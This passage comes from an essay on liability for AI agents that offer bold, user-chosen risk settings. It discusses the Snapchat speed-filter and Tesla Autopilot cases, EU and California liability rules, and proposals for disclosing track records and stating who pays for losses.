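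A Georgia appeals panel let the claim proceed on causation too, Mealey's (2023) reported. Snap then settled in October 2026, just before the trial, without admitting liability (Manins, 2026, *Snapchat settles lawsuit over the app's discontinued speed filter*), so no jury considered the speed filter. The company denied that the evidence showed the filter had caused the crash. It had withdrawn the filter in 2021 because, it told WSB-TV, few people used it.

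So the case doesn't establish that Snap was at fault. Goldman, in *Snapchat May Have a Duty Not to Design Dangerous Software*, warns that lawyers may read too much into the 2022 ruling, which only partly answers one of several questions. But the court's reasoning applies even more strongly to a risk setting, because Snapchat only displayed a driver's speed, while a driving agent chooses it. The court also noted that Snap may have released new versions after learning how people used the filter. A developer that updates its agent every few weeks would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee what bold users do with it.

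### Tesla's share of a fatal crash

In April 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla argued that the driver was entirely at fault (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2025). In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. The company owed $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

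Tesla has appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company shouldn't be punished for a crash that was mainly the driver's fault. But punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved, not on its 33% share of responsibility for the crash. The size of the punitive award is easier to criticise, since it is nearly five times what Tesla owes in compensation. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the limit is based on Tesla's own share of the compensation, it would be about $128 million.

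The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also supports Tesla, objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. The Chamber listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

Even if the verdict survives, other juries can decide differently. But this jury blamed the driver twice as much as Tesla and still made Tesla pay, which is strong evidence that a user's carelessness doesn't remove the developer's liability. The driver was inattentive, though, which isn't the same as choosing danger. If someone picked Tesla's Mad Max profile and then hit a pedestrian, a jury might blame the driver more for choosing that profile, but it might also blame Tesla more for offering it.

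### The rules in Europe and California

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it.

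To decide whether a product is defective, courts consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. Under the directive's preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. A driver reaching for a phone would probably qualify, but someone who deliberately disabled a safeguard to race through a town might not. The EU's AI Act defines foreseeable misuse more broadly, as misuse that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour." It requires developers of high-risk systems to assess the dangers of such misuse, though the EU has moved to postpone those duties.

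A user who selects a bold profile from the developer's own menu is using the product as the developer intended, so the profile has to be safe enough for that use. Designing the agent to learn boldness from its users doesn't avoid the problem either. Under the preamble, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.

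The directive also stops a manufacturer from reducing what it owes a victim because someone else contributed to the harm. Suppose a delivery robot on a bold setting causes a cyclist €300,000 of harm, and a court finds its defective design one-third responsible and its owner two-thirds. The owner can pay only €50,000. If each party owed just its own share, the cyclist would get €100,000 from the manufacturer and €50,000 from the owner, half the total. Under the directive, the manufacturer owes the cyclist the full €300,000, regardless of any contract with the owner, and can then try to recover part of it from the owner.

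These rules cover death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. They don't cover purely financial losses, so a saver whose agent made a bad trade or a bookkeeper who lost her job over a false accusation would have to rely on national law. The European Commission proposed separate rules to make it easier to sue over careless uses of AI, but abandoned them in 2025.

Under California's AB 316, which has applied since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out Sparrow's argument as a legal defence for both developers and users. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or share the blame with somebody else. For example, a car's developer can argue that the user chose to speed.

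Deferring to the user could increase the user's share of the blame, which would save the developer money in places where each party pays only its own share. But it is unlikely to remove the developer's liability when a foreseeable use of its product injures a stranger. It is more likely to do so when the losses are financial and fall only on a user who knew the risks and chose them.

### Publishing results and promising to pay

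Clatterbuck and colleagues take the disclosure rules for US retirement plans as a model for the track records that developers should publish. Under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 and later regulations, plans must tell savers what each fund has returned over 1, 5 and 10 years, unless its return is fixed. They must compare those returns with a suitable market index over the same periods and present the options in a chart that makes them easy to compare.

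A saver mainly needs to know what could happen to their own money, but a driving agent's figures should also include the risk to people outside the car. The numbers below are invented, and the benchmark is human drivers on similar roads instead of the market index.

| Results over one year | Cautious | Standard | Bold | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 20 million | 40 million | 2 million | 500 million |
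| Minutes saved on a 20-mile trip, compared with Cautious | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Crashes injuring someone outside the car | 20 | 44 | 4 | 600 |
| Such crashes per million miles | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.6–1.5 | 0.8–1.5 | 0.5–5.1 | 1.1–1.3 |

Bold cars injured people twice as often as cautious ones, but with only four crashes, their true rate could be lower than the cautious rate or several times higher. If the same rate continued for 20 million miles, the plausible range would narrow to about 1.4–2.7 times the cautious rate. By then bold cars would have caused 40 injury crashes, about 20 more than cautious cars would have, so the developer shouldn't wait for certainty before restricting the bold profile. The profile may not account for the whole difference, because people who choose it may also drive at busier times or take over from the car more aggressively.

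Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that figures like these are harder to produce for agents calibrated to individuals. A developer could group such agents by how they behave, for example by reporting combined figures for all cars that averaged 5 to 10 mph over the speed limit.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also want developers to state which losses they will cover, since people may avoid agents if they fear unknown legal bills. Their example is Google's promise to users of its Duet AI tool who face a copyright claim that "we will assume responsibility for the potential legal risks involved." Adobe, Microsoft and IBM have made similar promises. For an agent that trades and drives, a statement might divide losses like this:

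| What happened | Who pays |
|---|---|
| A trade within the user's chosen setting lost money | The user |
| The agent broke a published limit or skipped a required question | The developer |
| The agent injured a stranger while using a permitted setting | The developer, with the user paying a fixed first part |
| The user disabled a safeguard, and the agent then injured a stranger | The user, with the developer paying whatever the user can't |

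The fixed first part is there because full cover could make reckless users even less careful, like the van owner whose insurer would pay for damage from the flooded road. The last row may go further than the law requires, but it means a stranger's compensation doesn't depend on how much money the reckless user has. The statement can only settle matters between the developer and the user. The stranger never agreed to it and can still sue either of them.

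A developer that promised to pay for the harm would also have to put a price on its boldest setting. By the earlier estimates, covering the harm that deference adds would cost about $2 per user a year in the middle case and $500 in the high one. A developer could easily add $2 to the subscription, but if its insurer charged $500, it would have a strong reason to withdraw the setting.
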